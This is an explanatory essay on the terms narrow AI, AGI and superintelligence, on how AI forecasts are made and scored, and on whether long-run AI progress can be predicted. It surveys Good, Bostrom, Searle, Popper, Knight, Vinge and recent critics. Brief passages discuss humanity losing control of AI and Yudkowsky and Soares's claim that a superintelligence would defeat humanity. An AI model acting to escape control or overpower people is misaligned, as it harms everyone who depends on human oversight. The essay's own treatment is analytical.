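# Narrow AI, General AI and Superintelligence, and Whether Long-Run AI Progress Can Be Predicted

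## What narrow AI, general AI, superintelligence and a forecast mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as recognising a face, translating a contract or choosing a chess move. Writers commonly sort these machines, real and imagined, by how much they can do. Narrow AI does one task or a small set of related tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would greatly outperform the best humans in almost every cognitive field.

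Many authors use these categories to limit their subject to the AI already in use, leaving out AGI and superintelligence. Some add that nobody can know how AI will develop in the long run. Whether the limit is sensible and whether the added claim is true are separate questions, and the answers depend a good deal on what the terms mean.

### Narrow AI and AGI

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a standard example of narrow AI. It could not have played draughts unless engineers had rebuilt it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a later example. Both are extremely good at what they do, and "narrow" refers only to the range of tasks a system can perform.

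Today's chatbots run on general-purpose models, which are broader than narrow AI. People can use one trained model for many different tasks, such as drafting a letter, fixing a program or summarising a court ruling, without rebuilding it for each. A general-purpose model is not necessarily AGI, because it might handle many kinds of task and still fall well short of people at many others.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud worried that new technologies, including AI that could replace people, would set off an arms race between major powers. He used the phrase for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that an organisation could use in essentially any phase of industrial or military work that would otherwise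 need a human mind. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. The definition is based on whether a machine can take over a person's job, and leaves open how it does so.

Few people in AI seem to have noticed Gubrud's use of the term. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes how it spread by another route. In about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the other options less. He learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

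Goertzel acknowledges that the term AGI is flawed. He says no real system will ever be completely general, because every system solves some kinds of problem better than others. He therefore treats generality as a matter of degree, and as distinct from intelligence. "Intelligence" is even harder to define, and Legg and a co-author once collected more than 70 definitions of it. There is still no agreed test for AGI, although several groups have proposed graded levels or numerical scores. Surveys of researchers often ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which roughly means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

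### Superintelligence

The idea of a machine far beyond human ability is older than either name for it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". Writers now usually call this loop recursive self-improvement. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

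*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the definition that most later writers follow in substance. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most capable people in "practically every field", and it counts social skills and general wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. "Practically every" is a weaker requirement than Good's "all", since one exception would not disqualify a machine. The definition does not specify what a superintelligence is made of, so it could be a single computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue.

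Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes organisations such as large companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom argues that they are not intellects and that they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

AGI and superintelligence are different levels of ability, but Good and Gubrud did not expect a long wait between them. Good guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the money. Gubrud argued that a computer that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, since the machine would not tire, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and could be copied, with no need to school each copy for twenty years. These guesses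 are not part of the definitions, so a person can accept both terms and still think that the gap between the two levels is wide, or that nobody will ever cross it.

### Searle's "weak AI" is about minds

Reference works often give "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI and "strong AI" as another name for AGI. This confuses how many tasks a machine can perform with a largely separate question about consciousness.

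The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, distinguished weak AI from strong AI. Weak AI is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, because they let psychologists state and test hypotheses precisely. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program literally is a mind, which understands things and has other mental states. A teaching text from the MIT Open Learning Library quotes a plainer version, in which Searle compares weak AI to studying the weather or the economy with computer models, which are useful without being the things they model.

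Searle accepted weak AI and attacked strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People pass him batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and passes symbols back out. Unknown to him, the writing contains stories and questions about them, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Some critics reply that the man is only one component and that the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head and still not know what any of the symbols meant, but many philosophers remain unpersuaded.

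Whether a program understands is a separate question from how many tasks it can do. Searle's main target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, for example whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. The program was clearly narrow AI, but its admirers made the strong claim that it understood the stories. The strong claim could also be false of a general system, so even a machine that could replace every office worker in a country would not settle Searle's dispute. Gubrud says that artificial general intelligence need not be conscious, and Bostrom leaves open whether a superintelligence would have experiences.

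The inventor Ray Kurzweil started the mix-up, or at least helped spread it early on. Goertzel recalls that Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what is now called AGI, and "narrow AI" for its opposite. Goertzel disliked this partly because Searle had already given "strong AI" another meaning, and partly because the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed an odd word for Deep Blue.

### What makes a statement a forecast

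A forecast here means a probability that a checkable event will happen by a given date. "AI will change everything" gives no probability, checkable event or date. Good came much closer when he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He named an event and a deadline, and put the probability above 50%. In the abstract of his paper, Bostrom says he will make a case for believing that superhuman AI will exist within the first third of the twenty-first century, which gives an event and a deadline but no probability.

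Forecasts about AI often come as a **median date**, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Her median date is 2045, but this doesn't mean she expects AGI that year. Someone planning for AGI by 2030, or for no AGI by 2100, needs the whole spread, because she gives each a 10% chance. A forecaster who gives the event less than a 50% chance of ever happening has no median date. When a survey reports a group's median, it is usually the middle answer, which can hide very wide disagreement.

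A **conditional forecast** applies only if a stated condition is met, so it can't be scored if the condition never comes about. In his paper, Bostrom estimated when the fastest supercomputers would match the raw processing power of a brain, starting from the December 1997 record of 1.5 trillion operations a second. If matching a brain takes 100 trillion operations a second, the date is 2004 if computer speed doubles every 12 months and 2008 if it doubles every 18 months. If it takes a thousand times more, the dates are 2015 and 2024. The twenty-year spread comes entirely from the conditions. The dates are for hardware alone, so human-level AI by any of them would also depend on somebody having written the software.

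To estimate a probability, forecasters usually look for a **reference class**, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. An insurer estimates how likely a house is to burn down by counting fires among similar houses. Choosing a reference class for AGI is much harder. A forecaster could use ambitious goals that AI researchers have set themselves, new technologies that transformed the economy, or measured trends that continued for another decade, and each would give a different probability. Good singled out the general problem of estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred when he wrote about how a machine might recall information.

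### Calibration and the Brier score

It is hard to show that a forecaster's probability was wrong from a single question, because events with a 10% chance still happen one time in ten. Over many questions, one can check the forecaster's **calibration**, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster has said "10%" a hundred times, about ten of those events should have happened.

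Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The **Brier score**, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures accuracy more fully. Take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all the questions:

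$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given on question $i$, $o_i$ is the outcome and $N$ is the number of questions. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gave 10% to an event that then happened scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 on that question, and one who gave it 90% scores 0.01.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
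|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Someone who answers "50%" to everything therefore scores 0.25, which makes a handy benchmark. The person who says "30%" every morning averages 0.21. A rival who says "80%" on a third of days and "5%" on the rest, and is well calibrated at both levels, averages 0.085. (Some forecasting tournaments add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure, so it is worth checking which version a study reports.)

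Squaring the gap has a purpose: it rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is $p$ but announces $q$, the score she should expect is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

She cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when $q = p$. Exaggerating in either direction costs her on average.

Good's forecast can now be roughly scored, because the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. If "more probable than not" meant 51%, he scores 0.26, and if it meant 90%, he scores a much worse 0.81. The phrase is vague enough to allow either score. In any case, one question is weak evidence of his skill as a forecaster.

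### Scope, forecast and claim about knowledge

Authors who set superintelligence aside tend to say one of three things, and often run them together in a single paragraph.

"I will not discuss superintelligence" is a choice of scope. It is not a claim about the future, so events cannot prove it wrong, but it may not suit the author's purpose. A manual on checking recruitment software for bias has no need to discuss superintelligence, even if its author expects it within five years. A fifty-year plan for a national economy might be much less useful if it left superintelligence out.

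"Superintelligence is far off" is a forecast, but nobody can score it until it has a date and a probability, such as "less than a 5% chance before 2060". It also needs evidence, just as "superintelligence is near" does.

The claim that nobody can know when superintelligence will arrive is about what the available evidence can support. It could be true whether superintelligence is two years away or two hundred, so it does not support the claim that superintelligence is far off. An author who makes both claims undermines the second with the first. Ignorance also does not imply a probability of zero, so someone who pleads ignorance and then plans as though superintelligence cannot happen is acting on a forecast that it will not.

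A claim to know the future should also specify which aspect of it is known, because a person can be confident about one aspect and unsure about another. I. J. Good thought he could say roughly when the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive, and that it would probably use a large artificial neural network, but he declined to guess the principles of the machines it would go on to design. Bostrom was similarly specific about Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every year or two. He doubted that it had much predictive power beyond about 2012. Processors might keep getting faster at the same rate after that, he added, but one could not use Moore's law to argue that they would.

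## The case for studying systems in use and leaving superintelligence aside

People leave superintelligence aside for different, sometimes opposite, reasons. ITIF (2016), a Washington think tank on technology policy, feared that myths about AI would frighten the public and hold back a useful technology. DAIR (2023), a research institute critical of the AI industry, published a reply to the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its writers were Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of language models. They wanted more regulation of AI companies and thought that talk of imaginary "powerful digital minds" was hindering it. The two groups would probably disagree about most AI laws, but both want the public to focus on the systems already in use.

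### Choosing a scope

Stanford University launched the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, in December 2014 to assess the field periodically for a century. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), covers eight areas of life, including transport, health care and education. AI was already starting to affect cities in these areas, according to Grosz and Stone (2018) in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*. Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* describes the report's setting as a typical North American city.

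Because Stone and colleagues' panel was writing about North American cities, it left out military uses of AI. That omission doesn't show that the panel thought military AI was unimportant, and the 2030 horizon need not imply a view about superintelligence either. The series is meant to run for a hundred years, so later panels can cover what the first one omitted.

A decision to set superintelligence aside easily turns into a forecast that it is far off. GeekWire, summarising the same report, told its readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares for at least the next 15 years. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, made the best-known remark of this kind in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* suggests that Ng does care about safety, despite how the remark sounds,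 and that he puts short-term problems first because he expects advanced AI to take longer. This is a charitable interpretation from an institute that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and organised the pause letter. If it is right, Ng's priorities depend on his timeline, and someone who expects AGI in five years could use the same reasoning to put the risks of advanced AI first.

### Harms that are happening now

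Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that the risks of AI are "real and here now, not in a science fiction future". The DAIR reply gives examples: workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies take for profit, and immigrants who face automated border controls. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay in Noema, adds Amazon warehouse workers, whose handheld devices calculate their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks.

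Harms like these have victims who can testify and companies that can be held responsible, and people can check whether a remedy worked. If face-recognition software makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people, a regulator can count the errors, order a fix and count again. But known faults can persist. In 2015 it came to light that image software had labelled Black people as gorillas. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, write that this was still happening more than eight years later. If companies leave such a visible fault unsolved for that long, there is a good case for more people working on present systems.

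Even measurable harms may go unmeasured. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, Mittelstadt and Wachter cite an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, but say nobody can be sure of AI's total environmental impact because the necessary data are not public. This is one reason the DAIR group wants the law to make companies document and disclose their training data and model designs.

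Another argument concerns urgency. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply on the website fast.ai, asked whether the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If they did, it argued, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres immediately, and if they did not, the threat seemed less pressing than the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, which were already under way. This is a fair challenge to the executives, but the urgency of a problem also depends on how long it takes to prepare, so a danger twenty years away is urgent today if the defences take twenty-five years to build.

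### Evidence and vague goals

Critics also object that claims about superintelligence have little evidence behind them. O'Sullivan says that the thinkers who developed the idea preferred thought experiments to data, and compares their work to medieval theology, although he grants that they clarified questions of control and long-term risk. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued on his blog The Technium that fears of an imminent superhuman AI depend on five assumptions, and that none of them was supported by evidence at the time. Two of these are that people will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like their own, and that intelligence can grow without limit.

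Kelly allowed that the two assumptions might come true later. Companies have since built general-purpose models, so the first now has some support, though the second still has very little. It is therefore better to examine the claims one at a time than to dismiss them together. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* lists both AI that writes award-winning literature and AI that enslaves humanity as "wild sci-fi stories", but a person could easily think the first likely and the second absurd.

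Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a more careful argument against AGI as a "north-star goal", meaning a single aim that guides the whole field of AI research. Their first complaint is that the shared term hides disagreement. For example, a system could meet OpenAI's public definition of AGI without meeting the one in its reported agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, the agreement counts AGI as achieved only when OpenAI develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

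Vague goals also make for bad experiments. If researchers don't specify what "general" means, they can count almost any result as progress towards generality and none as evidence against it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of the word in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and how well it performs on new data. They recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them.

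Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather drop AGI as a goal than define it better, because people usually adopt it to unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and because the word attracts hype however carefully researchers use it. They admit that they cannot rule out that a better definition would work, and they discuss a 2023 proposal by Morris and others for levels of AGI, similar to the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

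This is a good argument against organising a science around AGI, but a weaker one for leaving AGI out of a book on policy. Several of the richest companies say they are trying to build it, and a government might want to know what would happen if they succeeded, even if the companies should have chosen a better goal. The vagueness of the term is also an equally good reason to doubt confident claims that AGI is far away.

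### Whether superintelligence distracts from present harms

Many of these critics believe that the focus on superintelligence takes scarce attention away from present harms. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, another co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", said of the pause letter, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." O'Sullivan writes that debating how to control an AGI that doesn't exist takes time away from dealing with algorithms that are harming millions. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, raised a similar worry about policymakers.

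Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online survey experiments in 2024. The 10,800 participants included 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They were assigned to read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's threat to human existence, its present harms, or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times* to keep the style uniform.

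Participants then rated the risks in up to three ways: whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should rate present harms lower. The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of present harms. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance, so the table uses their adjusted p-values.

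| Rating of present harms | First measured | June study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |

Only one of the six estimates suggests distraction. It narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the effect did not recur in the larger June study. A rough calculation from the unadjusted June figures is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points in perceived impact. The extinction headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In every group in June, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

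This is fairly good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about money and laws, because a survey respondent can give every risk a ten, but a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on two problems. The participants were also members of the public in a single survey, so the results can't show how ministers, donors or editors respond to years of such talk. Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

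Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want to mobilise the public on AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they report that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, warnings of extinction are a poor way to capture public attention, which makes them a less powerful distraction from present harms. The result also gives campaigners a practical reason to talk about those harms, whatever they believe about the distant future.

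The critics rely on examples for their claims about money and laws. O'Sullivan says that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, have put significant funding into AI safety research, and that young researchers go where the funding is. He also cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models, and Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which concentrated on extreme risks. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) But O'Sullivan acknowledges that the order also covered civil rights, labour and discrimination, and that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms as well as future ones. His examples show that long-term risks received money and attention. To show that present problems received less as a result, he would need to know what the same donors and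 legislators would have done otherwise, and some of them might have done nothing about AI.

### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

The June 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop AI, which encourages investment in technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also argued that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. In *Scientific American* the same year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused corporate AI labs of using pseudoscientific research reports to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

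O'Sullivan develops the argument furthest. In his account, executives who warn of catastrophe while building the technology make themselves look like the only people responsible enough to handle it. A prediction that AGI is five to twenty years away suits them because that is soon enough to justify huge investment now and far enough away to postpone accountability.

The critics are right that these companies have a financial interest, so people should be suspicious of executives' predictions about their own products. But a claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. A company that sells flood defences gains from flood warnings, and people can still check those warnings by looking at the river.

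Frightening talk also may not help the industry overall. ITIF thought that fear would damage AI's progress. Biden's order told developers of the largest models to share technical information with the government, which suggests that such talk did not succeed in preventing regulation. The talk may attract both investors and regulators, in which case its net effect on a company would depend on which group acts faster.

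In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) object to the editorial for a different reason. They say that influential actors should consider the consequences of being wrong, and that *Nature*'s editors failed to do so. If the editors are mistaken about extinction, the harm is far greater than some wasted research money. This does not show that the risk is large, but it means the editors needed to argue that it is small enough to ignore, and pointing out who benefits from the discussion doesn't do that.

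### How a 2016 report on narrow AI has aged

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* is a good test of what an author loses by concentrating on narrow AI. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published the report in October 2016, before general-purpose models existed. The report gave superintelligence about a page and concluded that concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy".

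The Council argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified. It reasoned that officials who learn to handle today's security, privacy and safety problems will be better prepared for worse ones. It also wanted some research on longer-term capabilities. If the Council is right, a government can choose these policies without settling when superintelligence will arrive, or whether anyone can know.

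Much of the Council's practical advice applies to chatbots at least as well as to the image-labelling programs of 2016. It warned that using AI to make decisions about people raises problems of fairness and accountability, that trained models fail in unpredictable ways, and that it may be impossible to give a simple explanation of why a model works. It expected AI to help both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. It told the government to monitor AI worldwide for early warning of important changes.

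The outdated advice was based on the assumption that each task needed its own system. The Council wrote that each application of narrow AI seemed to need its own methods, so generalising one solution into broadly applicable intelligence wasn't feasible. It listed translation and image recognition as separate narrow applications, but a single general-purpose model now does both, along with programming and many other tasks. This doesn't prove that AGI has arrived or soon will, but it removes one of the Council's reasons for seeing a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI.

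The same assumption shaped its advice on regulation. The Council recommended starting from the rules that already cover a product, such as a car or an aircraft, and asking whether AI requires changes to them. That approach still works for a car, but it works less well for a model that answers medical questions, drafts contracts and writes computer programs, because no single product regulator covers all three. Biden's order regulated the model itself, before anyone had turned it into a particular product, by setting duties according to how much computing power a developer used to train it.

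General-purpose models are also harder to test. The Council gives the example of a company that trains a model to spot fraudulent logins. In the Council's general account of machine learning, the developer then checks the model on past cases held back from training. Users of a general-purpose model bring tasks that nobody thought to test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite this as a flaw in AGI projects, since engineers can't easily test a system under standard operating conditions if its makers advertise it for every environment. Their point is strong, and it is also a reason to study general systems closely.

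The Council's discussion of jobs relied on an analysis by White House economists, who expected automation to hurt lower-wage workers most. That expectation fits warehouse robots better than software that drafts contracts and writes programs, since people who do that work are often well paid. The economists may still turn out to be right about the net effect on wages.

The report's boldest forecast is in its covering letter, where two senior White House science officials called it very unlikely that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. Some readers objected at once. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) mocked the report for comparing AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought the evolution of the human brain was a closer comparison, and he suspected that officials had played AI down to avoid alarming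 the public.

The claim that the same policies would suit either future already looks doubtful, even though nobody has built a superintelligence. Rules on bias and privacy make sense in both. But a government that takes the larger fears seriously also has reason to ask who is training the most powerful models and to require safety results before anyone uses them. The Council's policies for cars, drones and login checks gave little reason to do either.

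## The claim that nobody can know how AI will develop in the long run

White House science officials forecast that human-level AI was very unlikely before 2036. Many authors say instead that nobody can know how AI will develop over decades. If these authors are right, the officials had no basis for their forecast, even if human-level AI does not arrive by then.

A philosopher, an economist, a science-fiction writer and two computer scientists have made serious arguments for this claim. The arguments concern different kinds of ignorance, so it helps to identify exactly what people can't know according to each one.

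### Popper on future discoveries

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, at least to the extent that new knowledge shapes it. His reasons were that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He was attacking the belief, which he found in Marx among others, that history follows laws that let people predict its course.

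Popper's reason for the second premise is that people can't know today what they will only discover tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will soon invent the wheel. A friend asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe the rim, the spokes and the axle, and in doing so he invents the wheel himself. Popper thought the limit applied to any scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine.

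AI is a good example of Popper's point. The National Science and Technology Council's 2016 advice is now outdated where it left out general-purpose models. But the Council could not have described those models, because Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the main design behind them, until 2017.

But Popper's argument is about the content of discoveries, and people can often predict the rate of progress without knowing the content. An engineer might expect batteries to be a third cheaper in five years without knowing which chemistry will make them so. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recall that a 1995 AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. By extending the line, Russell and Norvig correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. They did not need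 to know how Deep Blue would choose its moves. Popper himself said that his argument still allowed some social predictions, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions.

This reply works less well for AGI than for chess, because chess players have an agreed rating scale and Kasparov's position on it was known. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say most other attempts to forecast AI have not been very effective, perhaps because they aimed at general machine intelligence, which has no such scale. Even if progress is steady, we can predict when AGI will arrive only if we also know how far there is to go. And if AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, Popper's argument still applies to predicting when someone will have it.

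### Knight on uncertainty without probabilities

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight asked when people have grounds for assigning a probability. They can work out the probability of a dice roll from the symmetry of the cube, and estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past cases. Knight also mentions champagne makers, who can't say which bottles will burst but know roughly how many will, so they can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost.

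Other situations are too unusual to belong to any group of similar cases. A manufacturer deciding whether to launch an unfamiliar product has no similar launches from which to calculate the odds of success. Knight used "risk" for the measurable cases and "uncertainty" for the rest. He thought most important business decisions involved uncertainty, and that profit was the reward for bearing it.

The arrival of AGI looks like uncertainty in Knight's sense. Nobody has built AGI, so there are no past arrivals to count, and the candidate reference classes lead to very different estimates.

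One reply is that people have to act anyway, and their plans imply a rough probability whether or not they write one down. In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the bets they would accept, which gives meaning to probabilities for events that can happen only once. Knight knew that business people form estimates and act on them, but he denied that such estimates have the same backing as an insurer's tables. The two views are compatible, since someone can say "10%" and also admit that the evidence would support 3% or 25% about as well.

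A forecaster's track record can sometimes support a prediction about an event that has no precedents. The forecaster may have made hundreds of earlier predictions about other unusual events, and anyone can check how well calibrated those were. But it is difficult to tell whether a good record on elections and wars is any guide to the forecaster's judgement about AI.

### Vinge on minds smarter than ours

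Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave the best-known argument that superintelligence would make the future unpredictable in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He started from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. People usually predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position, and they can't do this with a mind much smarter than their own. Once such minds make the important decisions, people's models of the future stop working. Vinge called this point the singularity, and said science-fiction writers had already found that they couldn't write plausibly about the world after it.

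Vinge's argument applies only to what happens after smarter minds arrive. It doesn't support the claim that nobody can know when superintelligence will arrive, and Vinge forecast the date himself in the same essay. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is about four years away.

Some things might be predictable even after superintelligence arrives. An amateur playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can predict that she will lose, even though she can't predict its moves. If she could, she would play as well as Stockfish. Similarly, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, though nobody can trace each of the water's molecules.

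Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the dangers of advanced AI, rely on this distinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They call predictions like the chess player's defeat "easy calls" and predictions like Stockfish's next move "hard calls". They consider it an easy call that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would defeat humanity, but a hard call when it would arrive and how it would win.

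The distinction is sound, and it corrects the common mistake of inferring that an outcome is unpredictable because the path to it is. Whether human extinction is an easy call is a separate question. People can be sure of losing to Stockfish because chess programs have beaten people many thousands of times and because everyone knows that Stockfish is designed to win. Nobody has a record of contests with superintelligences, and Yudkowsky and Soares's critics dispute their account of what one would try to do. Optimists could use the same distinction to argue that AI will obviously make people richer even though nobody can say how, and they would need the same kind of evidence.

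### Narayanan and Kapoor on the probability of extinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a narrower and more practical argument. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they object to governments using estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, though not to researchers making them. They say a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification, so it needs to be able to explain where its numbers came from. They consider three possible sources.

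Car insurers can estimate risk by counting past cases, but human extinction from AI has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases to count. People have tried using the extinctions of animals, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether people can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

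A forecaster could also use a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physicists can relate an asteroid's energy to how often asteroids of that size strike and how much damage they do. From this they can estimate the chance of an impact large enough to end civilisation, although nobody has seen one. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption much less reliable than anything in the asteroid calculation, and such estimates don't address the loss of control over AI.

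That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might come up with, and no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster.

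Forecasters' track records can't easily settle the disagreement, because small probabilities are very hard to check against outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good except that she never says less than 1%. The two differ only on rare events, and then only slightly, so it would take about a trillion forecasts for the second forecaster's Brier score to reveal her error reliably. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take about a hundred million. Track records did not settle the matter in the 2022 tournament either, where accuracy on short-range questions did not correlate with participants' views about long-range risk.

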